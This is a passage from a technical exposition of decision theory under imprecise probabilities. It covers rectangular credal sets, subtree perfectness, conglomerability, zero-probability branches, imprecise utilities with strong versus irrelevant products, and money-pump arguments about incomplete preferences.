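If every Xi is maximal on its own branch, none of the terms is positive, so Y does not beat X. If some Xj is not maximal, X is not maximal either, by the earlier argument for backward mixture.

For E-admissibility, suppose that each Xi maximises expected value under some conditional distribution pi after Si. Since the credal set is rectangular, it contains a distribution that combines all of these conditionals with any permitted branch probabilities. Under that distribution, X is the best plan. Conversely, if X is best under some p in the set, each Xi is best under p's conditional distribution after Si, because p(Si) is positive.

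If every branch has positive lower probability, a plan that includes a locally unacceptable choice is itself unacceptable under both maximality and E-admissibility. This is the second half of the arguments for the two criteria, and it is why backward elimination works for both. Marginal extension guarantees the other half, that locally acceptable choices always combine into an acceptable plan. The credal set for the single coin is not a marginal extension, and locally acceptable choices can combine into an unacceptable plan. After either result of the first toss, both the ticket and the 0.45 are acceptable under both criteria. At the start, the plan to take 0.45 either way is unacceptable, because keeping the ticket is worth at least 0.50 under every distribution. Free recombination of the local choices would still allow all four plans, including this one.

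Huntley and Troffaes (2012), in *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees*, give an example with a credal set of two distributions. The first event has two equally likely results, and a second event has probability 0.6 under one distribution and 0.4 under the other, whatever the first result. The person chooses between two options after each result. When the choice is judged after the first result, both options are E-admissible in either case, but only two of the four plans are E-admissible at the start, one for each distribution. The tree is still subtree perfect, because each option appears in an E-admissible plan.

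The assumption of positive lower probabilities matters even for rectangular sets. Choosing the gamble whose worst reward is highest is the same as Gamma-maximin with a credal set that contains every distribution. This set is rectangular, but every branch has a lower probability of zero. Huntley and Troffaes consider a chance node with a reward of 0 on one branch and, on the other, a choice between a reward of 2 and another option. At the start, both plans are acceptable because each has a worst reward of 0, but at the later decision node only the reward of 2 is acceptable.

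Interval dominance fails even with marginal extension and positive probabilities. In the earlier counterexample, the person chooses between X and Y if B occurs and otherwise receives Z. Under marginal extension, the plan with Y still has a lower prevision of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the plan with X still has an upper prevision of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Since 1.5 is less than 2, the plan with Y does not interval-dominate the plan with X.

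Under marginal extension, interval dominance accepts every plan X that combines locally acceptable choices Xi, but it may accept other plans too. If no Xi is interval dominated on its own branch, the upper prevision of each Xi is at least as high as the lower prevision of any alternative on that branch. Averaging over the branches preserves this relation, so no other plan interval dominates X.

### Why decision nodes still cause trouble

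The result for chance nodes is enough when no path through the tree has more than one decision node. A person with rectangular beliefs can then choose locally by Gamma-maximin, maximality or E-admissibility and end up with exactly the plans she would have accepted at the start. Gamma-maximin keeps this property in larger trees because it ranks every pair of gambles. Huntley and Troffaes conclude that it is subtree perfect whenever every event has a positive lower probability and marginal extension holds at the chance nodes. The same conditions suffice for Gamma-maximax, which picks the gamble with the highest upper prevision.

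Maximality and E-admissibility can still fail when one decision follows another. Suppose the coin model allows free recombination and someone offers the person 0.46 for her ticket before the first toss. She can also wait and, as before, exchange it for 0.45 after the toss. The early offer rules out the plan to wait and then take 0.45 either way, which is certain to leave her 0.01 worse off. It does not rule out the other three plans, whose values range from 0.42 or less to 0.54 or more. But if she waits, both criteria allow her to take 0.45 after either heads or tails. By choosing freely among the permitted options at each node, she may turn down 0.46 and finish with 0.45. Under Gamma-maximin, she avoids this by selling the ticket at once for 0.46.

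The same failure can occur with no chance node between the decisions, as it did with the earlier gambles on one coin toss. In that example, all the uncertainty resolves in a single step, so the credal set is already rectangular. Changing how the person combines marginal and conditional beliefs could not help, because the failure comes from the lack of a complete ranking.

The table separates the two sources of disagreement for trees in which every event has a positive lower probability.

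| Criterion | Chance nodes, any credal set | Chance nodes, marginal extension | Decision nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Gamma-maximin | Can fail | Agrees | Agrees |
| Maximality | Can fail | Agrees | Can fail |
| E-admissibility | Can fail | Agrees | Can fail |
| Interval dominance | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

At chance nodes, "agrees" means that the acceptable plans are exactly the combinations of acceptable local choices. Maximality and E-admissibility meet this standard for any credal set if only one branch contains a choice, so the failures listed for them in the first column arise only when choices on different branches must be combined.

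### Rectangularity in other models of ambiguity

Gamma-maximin ranks gambles by their lowest expected utility across the set of distributions. In the smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, a person instead assigns probabilities to the distributions. She calculates a gamble's expected utility under each distribution, applies an increasing function φ, and averages the results using those probabilities. If φ is concave, she dislikes ambiguity.

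Savochkin and colleagues ask when this model satisfies both dynamic consistency and consequentialism for a fixed division of the states into two events. They assume that φ is smooth and strictly concave and that each event contains at least two states the person considers possible. Under a further technical condition, they find only three cases. In the first, there is no ambiguity about which event will occur. In the second, there is no ambiguity about what happens within either event. If both stages involve ambiguity, φ must have the exponential form

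φ(z) = −ke^(−γz) + c,

with k and γ positive. This form implies constant absolute ambiguity aversion, which means that adding the same sure amount of utility to every option never changes the person's choice. Her beliefs must also satisfy a counterpart of rectangularity, under which her ranking of gambles within an event does not depend on how probable she takes that event to be. Savochkin and colleagues give an example with four states to show that the third case isn't empty, but conclude that the scenarios are narrower than one might have expected.

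Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, find a similar restriction for a wider class of preferences over consumption streams. They study people who value a stream recursively, combining the utility of present consumption with a one-step-ahead assessment of the rest of the stream. They derive a "generalized rectangularity" equation, which reduces to Epstein and Schneider's condition under Gamma-maximin. In general, the equation means that a person's assessment of the next step determines her assessment of the whole future.

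Under the usual monotonicity axiom, they show that all such preferences have constant absolute ambiguity aversion. If the person also likes hedging in Gilboa and Schmeidler's sense, her preferences must be variational, meaning that she values each option at the minimum, over all distributions, of its expected value plus a penalty attached to the distribution. Gamma-maximin is the special case in which this penalty is zero inside the credal set and infinite outside it. The restriction fits poorly with experiments by Baillon and Placido, which suggest that people become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off. Marinacci and colleagues propose a weaker monotonicity axiom that allows for this. They find that recursivity alone places no restriction on attitudes to uncertainty in problems over a short period where only final wealth matters.

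## Infinitely many possibilities and events of probability zero

The results so far concern chance nodes with finitely many branches, and most also require every branch to have a positive lower probability. If a node has infinitely many branches, planning ahead and choosing step by step can disagree even for someone who maximises expected utility with a single distribution. If a branch may have probability zero, an agent's credal set can fail to determine what she should choose there.

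### Conglomerability

Suppose a person will learn which cell of a partition contains the truth, for instance by seeing the result of an experiment. Her set of desirable gambles is conglomerable for that partition if it satisfies this condition for every gamble f:

if she accepts "f on B, otherwise nothing" for every cell B, then she accepts f.

The condition doesn't apply to cells where f is zero everywhere. With finitely many cells, the condition follows from additivity, because f is the sum of its parts on the cells and a coherent set contains every finite sum of its members. Additivity doesn't cover infinite sums, and de Finetti discovered in 1930 that the condition can fail when there are infinitely many cells.

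*Basic ideas underlying conglomerability and disintegrability* (Berti, Miranda and Rigo, 2017) discusses an example of Walley's that contains a simple case of this failure. We can picture it as a lottery. A fair coin is tossed, and then a whole number n from 1 upwards is drawn. After tails, n has probability 2/3ⁿ, which is 2/3 for 1, 2/9 for 2, and so on. After heads, all numbers are equally likely, so each has probability zero. The person will hear the number but not the result of the toss.

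Her probabilities are finitely additive, so if A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. They are not countably additive, because the same rule fails for an infinite list of events. After heads, each number has probability zero, yet some number is certain to come up.

Let f pay 1/4 after tails and lose 3/4 after heads. Before she hears the number, its expected value is

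1/2 × 1/4 − 1/2 × 3/4 = −1/4,

so she rejects it. Now suppose she hears the number n. The probability of tails together with n is 1/3ⁿ, and the probability of heads together with n is zero. By Bayes' rule she is certain of tails, so f is worth 1/4 to her. This is true for every n, so each conditional judgement favours a gamble that she rejects outright.

Every branch here has positive probability, but the law of total expectation still fails, because the probabilities of the separate numbers add up to only 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2.

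If she can accept or decline f after hearing the number, then by backward induction she should accept it every time. As a plan, this is worth −1/4, which is worse than always declining. The normal form has no solution. Accepting f only for numbers up to k is worth a quarter of 1/3 + … + 1/3ᵏ, which rises towards 1/8 as k grows. She can improve any plan that declines f for some number by accepting it for that number too. The only plan she can't improve this way is to accept f every time, which is worth −1/4.

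She can also lose money for certain. If she holds f, she will pay 0.2 to get rid of it before she hears the number and another 0.2 to get it back afterwards, whatever the number is.

### The condition for credal sets

With two branches, a plan's lower prevision at the start is never below the value built up from the worst cases on the branches. For lower previsions, as Berti and colleagues explain, Walley's version of conglomerability extends this inequality to infinite partitions:

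L(Z) ≥ L(L(Z | S)) for every gamble Z.

In the lottery, the left-hand side is −1/4 for f and the right-hand side is 1/4. Zaffalon and Miranda's dynamic consistency is stronger because it requires the two sides to be equal.

A credal set can be conglomerable even if none of its members is. Walley's full example adds a second distribution in which heads and tails swap roles, so the number n has probability 1/2ⁿ after heads and every number has probability zero after tails. The credal set contains both distributions and all their weighted averages. When the person hears a number, the probability of heads can now be anything from 0 to 1, so the conditional lower prevision of f is −3/4 and she no longer accepts it. The only gambles she accepts no matter which number she hears are those that cannot lose, and she also accepts these before hearing a number. But the model is not dynamically consistent,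 because the lower prevision of f is −1/4 at the start and −3/4 when she calculates it from the branches.

### Whether rationality requires it

De Finetti did not accept conglomerability as a requirement of rationality. By his standard, a person is incoherent only if a bookmaker can find a finite combination of bets that guarantees her a loss. No finite combination does this in the lottery. To be certain of profiting from her, the bookmaker needs her to be willing to bet after each of infinitely many numbers.

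He also maintained that anyone who requires the condition for a wide class of countable partitions has to accept countable additivity, and so can't treat all whole numbers as equally likely. A theorem by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, which Berti and colleagues present, supports this claim. Any finitely additive distribution is a weighted average of a countably additive one and a "purely" finitely additive one. The weight on the purely finitely additive one measures how badly conglomerability can fail. It is the least upper bound, over all events and countable partitions, of the amount by which an event's probability exceeds its highest conditional probability in any cell. In the lottery the weight is 1/2, and heads reaches this bound because its probability is 1/2 unconditionally and zero given any number.

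An older example by Paul Lévy shows that two partitions can require different probabilities for the same event. It uses pairs of whole numbers (i, j), where each pair has probability zero but each value of i and each value of j has positive probability. Given any i, only finitely many values of j are smaller, so the probability that i ≤ j is 1. Given any j, only finitely many values of i are less than or equal to j, so the same event has probability zero. Whatever unconditional probability a person gives this event, she violates the condition for at least one of the two partitions.

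Walley agreed that an infinite sum of acceptable gambles need not be acceptable. He made an exception for gambles that each depend on a different cell of one partition, because only one of them can take effect. Whichever number comes up in the lottery, the person will have a single bet in force, one she was willing to make. Miranda and Zaffalon, in *Conglomerable coherence*, identify this exception as the main difference between Walley's theory and that of Williams, who allowed only finite sums. The two theories coincide when there are finitely many possibilities.

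One objection to Walley's reasoning is that it may rule out even some countably additive distributions. Under some technical conditions, a distribution that isn't additive over a larger infinity of events fails conglomerability for some partition of that size. Miranda and Zaffalon avoid most of this difficulty by requiring conglomerability only for the partitions under consideration, which in a decision tree are those that describe what the person will learn.

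Zaffalon and Miranda gave a different argument for conglomerability, based on commitments over time, in *Probability and time* (2013), and they restate and extend it in *Desirability foundations of robust rational decision making*. They distinguish the gambles a person accepts now, on condition that B occurs, from those she will accept once B has occurred. The two need not match, but she may decide now that her present conditional judgements will govern her later choices. Her present beliefs and future commitments then date from the same moment, so she can't explain a conflict between them as a change of mind. Zaffalon and Miranda call the absence of such conflict strong temporal coherence and prove that it is equivalent to conglomerability.

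In the lottery, a person who makes this decision has agreed to take f after every number. Some number is certain to come up, so she has in effect agreed to f, which she currently refuses. She could limit her commitment to numbers up to a million, a plan worth almost 1/8. But if she leaves her choice open for larger numbers, she will accept f after those too, since she will then be certain of tails.

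The argument therefore has most force against someone who uses a model to guide later choices. A person who needs only unconditional judgements can ignore it, as Zaffalon and Miranda accept. They also assume "perfect information", meaning that B is everything relevant she learns. In 2013 they also assumed that she had enough time and resources to examine her evidence properly. They now require only that her judgements be no stronger than her evidence and resources justify, which she can always achieve by making them less precise. If her values are also in question, they further assume that only B can affect them. For example, a financial loss unrelated to the problem could make her more averse to risk, which would give her reason to abandon her commitments.

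### Starting from the parts

With one partition, even an infinite one, a person can always combine a coherent marginal model and a coherent conditional model for each cell into a conglomerable joint model, the marginal extension. As in the finite case, it contains the sums g + h of a marginal part g and a conditional part h.

This set is coherent because every g + h can win. If g is not zero, it is positive on at least one cell, because the marginal model contains no gamble that cannot win. For g + h never to win, h would have to lose in every state of that cell, but a coherent conditional model contains no such gamble. If g is zero, h is desirable on some cell and so can win there. The set is also conglomerable, because h may already combine acceptable gambles from infinitely many cells.

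The marginal extension can differ from the model she began with, even if that model was a single distribution. If we split her beliefs about the lottery into beliefs about the number and beliefs about the toss given each number, the conditional beliefs give tails probability one for every number. The marginal extension therefore gives heads probability zero instead of 1/2.

Miranda, Zaffalon and de Cooman (2011), in *Conglomerable Natural Extension*, show that Walley's general procedure for extending a person's judgements doesn't always give the least committal conglomerable model, although it does for marginal extension. Some sets of judgements have no conglomerable extension. Imposing conglomerability can also change the conclusions considerably. Zaffalon and Miranda mention a model that gives no information about which of two possibilities is true, but assigns them precise probabilities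 once an analyst makes it conglomerable.

### A branch that may have probability zero

In the next tree, an event S has a probability between 0 and 0.2. If S doesn't occur, the person receives 3. If it does, she chooses between 4 for certain and a bet that pays 10 if another event, E, occurs and nothing otherwise. She judges the probability of E given S to be between 0.7 and 0.8.

| Choice if S occurs | Value at the start if S has probability 0 | Lowest value at the start if S has probability 0.2 | Lower prevision at the start | Lower prevision after S |
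|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on E | 3 | 3.8 | 3 | 7 |
| Take 4 | 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 4 |

At the start, Gamma-maximin ranks the two plans equally. Maximality and E-admissibility also accept both, because the plans have the same expected value under any distribution that gives S probability zero. After S, however, she strictly prefers the bet, which is worth at least 7, to the alternative, which is worth 4.

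Her preference after S came from a conditional judgement that we stated separately. If we try to derive it from the joint credal set, we may not get it back. The standard rule, conditional natural extension, updates every distribution by Bayes' rule when S has positive lower probability. When the lower probability of S is zero, the rule sets

L(f | S) = the lowest payoff of f on S.

The judgement about E is then lost, and the bet has a lower prevision of 0 and an upper prevision of 10. Gamma-maximin therefore selects the 4, while maximality and E-admissibility allow either choice.

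The rule has this effect because L(f | S) is the highest price at which the person would agree now to buy f, with the sale cancelled unless S occurs. At a price m, she receives f − m on S and nothing elsewhere. If some distribution gives S probability zero, the purchase has an expected value of zero under that distribution at any price, so its lower prevision cannot be positive. A credal set commits her only to gambles that have positive lower previsions or that can win and cannot lose. She will therefore buy only at prices low enough to rule out a loss.

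An analyst could discard the distributions that give S probability zero and update the others, a method known as regular extension. In this tree, it would recover the range from 0.7 to 0.8. The method gives no answer when every distribution gives S probability zero, which is common with continuous quantities. Suppose two quantities are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation 0.8. The first has probability zero of being exactly 1. But if it is exactly 1, the usual formula gives the second a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so the second is positive with probability about 0.91.

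We can't avoid such cases by giving every branch a positive probability, because at most countably many mutually exclusive events can have one, and an exact measurement has uncountably many possible values. Some philosophers still wanted every possible event to have positive probability, a condition called regularity. Zaffalon and Miranda trace it to Abner Shimony, who noticed that a gamble that can win and cannot lose may have an expected value of zero, in which case de Finetti's theory gives no reason to accept it. Williams's theory avoids the problem by making all such gambles desirable from the outset, whatever the probability of winning.

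### What desirable gambles add

A general set of desirable gambles can also include some gambles that can lose and have a lower prevision of exactly zero. These lie on the border of the set, and a credal set doesn't determine which of them the person accepts. In the tree, exchanging the sure 4 for the bet pays 6 if S and E both occur, −4 if S occurs without E, and nothing if S does not occur. The lower prevision of this exchange at the start is zero. She can include it in her set to record that she would prefer the bet if S occurred.

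Someone who would rather work with probabilities can record the same preference with a conditional lower prevision alongside the joint one. Walley showed that whenever two such models are coherent with each other, some set of desirable gambles yields both, even if S has lower probability zero. But sets of desirable gambles can also express distinctions that no collection of lower previsions captures. Zaffalon and Miranda describe two people who both give heads and tails probability 1/2. One accepts only gambles with a positive expected value, while the other also accepts any even-money bet on tails. All their lower previsions, conditional and unconditional, are nevertheless the same.

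For decision trees, this extra information removes one source of disagreement between planning ahead and choosing step by step. Suppose a person follows a version of maximality in which she rejects an option whenever her set contains the exchange of that option for an available alternative. The exchange of the sure 4 for the bet pays nothing outside S, so her set conditional on S contains it exactly when her original set does. She therefore prefers the bet after S exactly when, at the start, she prefers the plan with the bet to an otherwise identical plan with the sure 4. At the start, she already rejects the plan to take 4, even if S has probability zero. This information doesn't affect gamma-maximin's comparison at the start, because gamma-maximin compares only lower previsions, and both plans still have a lower prevision of 3.

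## Sets of utilities as well as probabilities

Every reward so far has been a known number of utiles, and only the probabilities have been imprecise. But people can be just as unsure of their values. Someone may know the odds exactly and still be unable to rank a career in law against one as a clarinettist. Zaffalon and Miranda showed that one set can represent imprecise beliefs and imprecise values together. To split this set into a set of probabilities and a set of utilities, a person has to assume that her values don't depend on the state of the world. This assumption has more than one precise version, and the choice of version affects whether planning ahead agrees with choosing step by step.

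### Acts as gambles on states and prizes

The framework comes from Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann. It has a set of states and a finite set of prizes. In each state, an act gives the person a lottery over the prizes with known chances. Her preferences between acts may be incomplete, but they must be transitive and satisfy independence, and she can't prefer an act to itself.

Zaffalon and Miranda also assume a worst prize, z. The agent prefers every other act to receiving z for certain in every state, so z fixes the zero of her utility scale. Earlier authors usually assumed a best act too, but the theory doesn't need one. If the worst prize differs from state to state, the prizes can be relabelled so that it is the same in every state.

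Suppose she can exchange an old act for a new one, and in a particular state the two acts give her these chances:

| | Prize x | Prize y | Worst prize z |
|---|---|---|---|
| New act | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Old act | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Difference | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The chances in each lottery sum to 1, so the differences sum to 0. We can therefore delete the column for z, since the other two differences determine it. Doing this in every state leaves one number for each pair of state and remaining prize, and these numbers form a gamble on those pairs.

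They can be read as lottery tickets. Each prize has its own tickets, and her chance of winning it is proportional to the number of those tickets she holds. If she accepts this gamble and the state occurs, she gains tickets for x and gives up tickets for y. Her utility is linear in tickets even if it isn't linear in money. Savage and Smith had already used probability as a currency in this way, but with a single prize.

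A gamble with some positive entries and no negative ones moves chances from z to better prizes, so anyone should accept it. Coherent sets of desirable gambles must include every such gamble. Zaffalon and Miranda prove that each preference relation with worst prize z corresponds to exactly one coherent set of desirable gambles on pairs, and vice versa.

If the person has no worst prize in mind, an analyst can always add one without committing her to anything else. But if she had any preferences to begin with, no set of expected utilities represents the extended preferences. Some larger extensions may have such a representation, but none of them is the smallest, so the analyst can't choose one on her behalf. In a later paper, Zaffalon and Miranda extend the theory to infinitely many prizes by no longer requiring the chances in each state to sum to 1.

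### One joint set for beliefs and values

If the person's preferences are precise, she has a non-negative weight Π(s, x) for each state s and prize x, and the weights sum to 1. She accepts an exchange if the weighted sum of its entries is positive. The weights factorise like a joint probability:

Π(s, x) = Π(s) × Π(x | s).

Here Π(s) is the probability of state s, and Π(x | s) is the utility of prize x in that state. The utilities in each state sum to 1. If an ordinary scale gives z, x and y the values 0, 3 and 7, dividing by their sum, 10, gives x a utility of 0.3 and y a utility of 0.7.

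This convention affects what counts as a belief. Suppose someone thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, but every prize is worth twice as much to her in the rain. Her joint weights then give rain a probability of 2/3. Someone who thinks rain has probability 2/3 and values the prizes equally in all weather has the same joint weights, so we can't tell the two people apart by their choices between acts.

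An agent with imprecise preferences has a closed convex set of joint weights, and lower previsions work as before. She can update them on information about the state but not on a prize, because prizes are not events that may or may not occur. If a state may have probability zero, the joint set does not determine her values in that state, just as it does not determine her beliefs on a branch of probability zero.

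Precise beliefs and precise values do not guarantee complete preferences. Suppose there are two states and two prizes, x and y, besides z. An agent assigns each state probability 1/2, and assigns utility 1/2 to receiving x in both states and to receiving y in both states. An act that pays x in the first state and y in the second could be worth anything from 0 to 1. It is worth 1 if she values only x in the first state and only y in the second, and 0 if she values only y in the first and only x in the second. To determine the act's value, we need to know how much she values each prize in each state.

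The joint model doesn't resolve Allais's paradox. *Nonlinear desirability theory* notes that the model can give the prizes a nonlinear utility but still combines gambles linearly, which rules out Allais's choices.

### State independence in two forms

Preferences are state independent if learning the state does not change the person's values. With a single joint model, this means Π(x | s) is the same for every s, so state independence is stochastic independence between states and prizes.

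With sets, the definition can apply to the set as a whole or to each of its members. The irrelevant product requires only that the set of possible utilities be the same after every state, so the utility may vary from state to state within that set. Strictly, any joint model at least as precise as this one also counts as an irrelevant product, but the name here refers to the least committal one, the marginal extension of her beliefs and values. The strong product requires the same utility to apply in all states, although she may not know which one.

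One of the intermediate notions also requires that her beliefs about the state not depend on the prize. *Irrelevant and independent natural extension for sets of desirable gambles* (2014) notes that the strong product rests on a more restrictive kind of independence than this. Zaffalon and Miranda prefer the one-way version because nobody updates their beliefs on a prize.

For example, let the first of two states have a probability p between 0.4 and 0.6, and let prize x have a utility u between 0.3 and 0.7. Prize y then has utility 1 − u. An act pays x in the first state and y in the second. Under the strong product, it is worth

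pu + (1 − p)(1 − u).

This is lowest, at 0.46, when p = 0.4 and u = 0.7, or when p = 0.6 and u = 0.3. It is highest, at 0.54, when both are low or both are high. A high u makes x more valuable but y less valuable, so the two effects nearly cancel. Under the irrelevant product, u can take one value in the first state, u1, and another in the second, u2. The act is then worth

pu1 + (1 − p)(1 − u2),

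which ranges from 0.30, when u1 = 0.3 and u2 = 0.7, to 0.70, when the values are reversed.

Now suppose the person learns the state first and then chooses between the prize on offer (x or y) and a lottery that gives x and y with probability 0.4 each and z otherwise. The lottery is worth 0.4u + 0.4(1 − u) = 0.4 whatever u is.

| Plan | Strong product | Irrelevant product |
|---|---|---|
| Take the prize in both states | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
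| Take x in the first state, the lottery in the second | 0.34 to 0.58 | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Take the lottery in the first state, y in the second | 0.34 to 0.58 | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Take the lottery in both states | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Once she knows the state, the lottery is worth 0.4 and the prize between 0.3 and 0.7. Both options are maximal, so she can choose either one in each state, which permits all four plans. Under the irrelevant product, all four plans are also maximal at the start. Under the strong product, the plan to take the lottery in both states is not maximal, because taking the prize in both states is worth at least 0.06 more for every permitted p and u. The other three plans are maximal, since each is better than any given rival for some value of u. The plans she accepts at the start therefore match her later choices only under the irrelevant product.

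Under the strong product, Gamma-maximin initially selects the prize in both states, with a lower prevision of 0.46, but after either state it selects the lottery. It selects the lottery throughout under the irrelevant product.

Mathematically, this is the same failure as in the example of one coin tossed twice, except that an unknown utility, rather than the coin's unknown bias, links the two branches.

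The irrelevant product achieves agreement by including some odd members. One of them assigns x a utility of 0.3 in the first state and 0.7 in the second, so on its own it would represent someone whose values depend on the state. State independence holds only for the range of utilities, not for every member of the set.

### Two readings of a credal set

Is the strong product dynamically consistent? Zaffalon and Miranda give two answers, because a set of probabilities or utilities can represent two different things.

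On a behavioural reading, the set summarises which exchanges the person will accept, and none of its members is a candidate for her true beliefs or values. The weakest combination of her beliefs and values then means what it did earlier, so it is the irrelevant product. The strong product commits her to more. For example, at the start she would swap the lottery in both states for the prize in both states. In each state alone, that swap could leave her 0.1 worse off, so nothing in the separate parts supports it. The strong product is therefore not dynamically consistent on this reading.

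On a sensitivity-analysis reading, one member of the set is correct, but the person doesn't know which. If she knows that the correct model is state independent, she should discard every candidate that isn't. The weakest combination now means the least committal model built only from state-independent candidates. That model is the strong product, so the strong product can be rebuilt from its own parts and counts as dynamically consistent.

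The second answer depends on redefining "weakest combination", and it doesn't change the plans in the table. On either reading, a person with the strong product rejects the lottery in both states at the start but accepts it after learning either state. The sensitivity-analysis reading at least explains why. The lottery is the better choice in the first state only if u is below 0.4, and in the second only if u is above 0.6. After learning the state, she may reasonably suspect that u meets the condition for that state, but she can't combine the two suspicions into a plan because u can't meet both conditions.

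### Galaabaatar and Karni's axioms

Economists had already used the strong product, though not under that name. Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni (2013) derived a set of probabilities and a set of utilities from axioms on incomplete preferences, assuming finitely many states and prizes. In their representation, a person prefers one act to another if the first has higher expected utility for every pairing of a probability distribution from one set with a utility function from the other.

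One of their axioms, dominance, is a version of the sure-thing principle. An act g gives a lottery in each state, and for each of these lotteries there is a constant act that gives it in every state. If the person prefers an act f to each of these constant acts, she must prefer f to g.

The irrelevant product can violate this axiom. Keep the ranges for p and u from the previous example, and let f and g pay the following lotteries, with z as the prize otherwise:

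| Act | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| f | 15% chance of x, 65% of y | 65% chance of x, 15% of y |
| g | 50% chance of x | 50% chance of y |

The advantage of f over a 50 percent chance of x in both states is 0.65 − u in the first state, which is at least −0.05, and 0.15 in the second. The lowest average advantage is 0.6 × (−0.05) + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.03, so she prefers f. By symmetry, she also prefers f to a 50 percent chance of y in both states. Dominance therefore requires her to prefer f to g.

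The advantage of f over g is 0.65 − u in the first state and u − 0.35 in the second. The first has its minimum of −0.05 at u = 0.7, and the second has the same minimum at u = 0.3. The irrelevant product allows both minimums at once, so the overall advantage can be −0.05 and she has no preference. Under the strong product, the overall advantage is always at least 0.11.

If she prefers f to g at the start, she loses that preference whichever state she learns is the true one, because in each state the advantage of f over g could be positive or negative. So a person who accepts dominance may make local choices that no longer match her plans, even though dominance seems to be a principle about reasoning state by state.

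Galaabaatar and Karni's other axiom on state independence limits how precise her preferences can be. Roughly, every utility in her set must remain compatible with her preferences when she uses it in every state. Zaffalon and Miranda translate the two axioms into conditions on lower previsions and prove that a joint model satisfies both if and only if it is the strong product of its parts. Dominance makes the model at least as precise as the strong product, and the other axiom makes it no more precise. The result also holds for infinitely many states.

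The theorem gives the strong product its first behavioural justification, but Zaffalon and Miranda still regard weaker models as more realistic for someone who reads the set behaviourally. Their later paper adds a technical reason to prefer weaker models, which is that a strong product may not exist when there are infinitely many states and infinitely many prizes, whereas the one-way irrelevant product always does.

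### Incomplete values with precise beliefs

Imprecise values cause the same problem even when beliefs are precise. If p is exactly 0.5 in the example, the act that yields x in the first state and y in the second is worth exactly 0.5 under the strong product, but it can still be worth anything from 0.30 to 0.70 under the irrelevant product.

Philosophers often discuss this disagreement using a case from Caspar Hare, which *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* retells. A fair coin toss has decided which of two opaque boxes contains a voucher for a ski holiday and which contains one for a beach holiday. One box also contains a dollar. The person has no preference between the holidays, and adding a dollar to either wouldn't change that. The question is whether she should prefer the box with the dollar.

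Suppose the ski holiday has utility u, the beach holiday 1 − u and the dollar 0.01, with u between 0.3 and 0.7. If u is the same for heads and tails, the box with the dollar is worth 0.51 and the other 0.50, whatever the value of u. If u can differ between heads and tails, the box with the dollar can be worth anything from 0.39 less to 0.41 more than the other, so maximality accepts either box.

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the first answer. The box with the dollar gives her the same chances of better outcomes, since she prefers each holiday with a dollar to the same holiday without one. The rival principle, statewise maximality, permits her to take the other box because it is certain not to give her a holiday she likes less than what is in the box with the dollar. One argument for that principle is that if she could see inside the boxes, she would have no preference,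 whatever she saw. So a person who wants her present preferences to match her informed ones has a reason to take the second answer.

### The money-pump argument

Incomplete values can lead to a loss even without uncertainty. Suppose a person has an apple and has no preference between it and an orange. She can trade the apple for the orange, and then trade the orange for the apple minus a small payment. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she has paid for an apple she already had. This example has the same structure as the three-gamble example of incompleteness, with values in place of states.

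The argument needs a preferential gap between the fruits. If she were indifferent between them, she would prefer the orange to the apple minus the small payment. With a gap, she prefers the apple to the apple minus the payment, but has no preference between either of them and the orange. No single utility function can represent this. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom on a pizza but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. A utility function would have to give all three toppings the same utility, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni over mushroom.

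Philosophers often infer incompleteness from cases of this sort, where a small improvement to one option fails to settle the choice. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions under which this inference is valid. They conclude that such cases need not make rational choice impossible.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls schemes like the fruit example non-forcing, because the person may make both trades but doesn't have to. She could stop at the orange, and the exploiter would then only have swapped one fruit for another. Gustafsson still thinks she makes a mistake if she completes both trades, and asks which of the two choices is the mistake.

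His answer relies on two premises. The first is that if a person with rational beliefs and preferences makes an irrational sequence of choices, at least one of those choices must be irrational. The second, which Machina called consequentialism, is that a choice at a later node should depend only on the options still open there. At the second node, she has no preference between the orange and the cheaper apple, and the free apple is no longer available, so the second choice can't be irrational, which means the first must be. Whether the first choice is irrational can't depend on what she does later, so she should refuse the first trade even if she would have stopped at the orange.

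This precaution protects her from the two-step scheme. Gustafsson then builds a longer scheme that exploits the precaution, in which she starts with the apple and receives up to four offers.

| Node | She can accept | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The apple, minus one payment | She goes to node 2 |
| 2 | The apple, minus two payments | She goes to node 3 |
| 3 | The orange | She goes to node 4 |
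| 4 | The orange, minus one payment | She keeps the apple |

At node 4, she could accept or refuse. At node 3, refusing might therefore leave her with the orange minus a payment and can't lead to anything she prefers to the orange, so she would accept the orange. At node 2, she effectively chooses between the apple minus two payments and the orange, and could choose either. At node 1, refusing might leave her with the apple minus two payments and can't lead to anything she prefers to the apple minus one. So she accepts the first offer and pays once, although she could have kept the apple without paying by refusing every offer.

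Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete. He claims that rational preferences should not lead to an irrational result in any possible situation, even if no one is likely to meet such an exploiter. A person can have complete preferences without storing a ranking of every pair of options, as long as she can rank any two when she compares them. Similarly, a calculator can add any two numbers without a list of all the sums.

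### Replies

At the start of the longer scheme, a person who compares whole plans by maximality accepts two results, the apple and the orange, both without payment. As in the earlier trees, she can carry out either plan without choosing against her preferences. The scheme works only because she can't count on herself to refuse the last offer.

Gustafsson replies that the argument for precaution does not depend on what she expects to do, so it applies even if she knows how she will break ties. To block it, an objector must hold that departing from her rule at the later node would be irrational, even though neither option there is worse than the other. The choice would then depend on more than her preferences between the remaining options, contrary to his second premise. The objector must therefore reject that premise, which is also the one Hammond and Machina disagree about.

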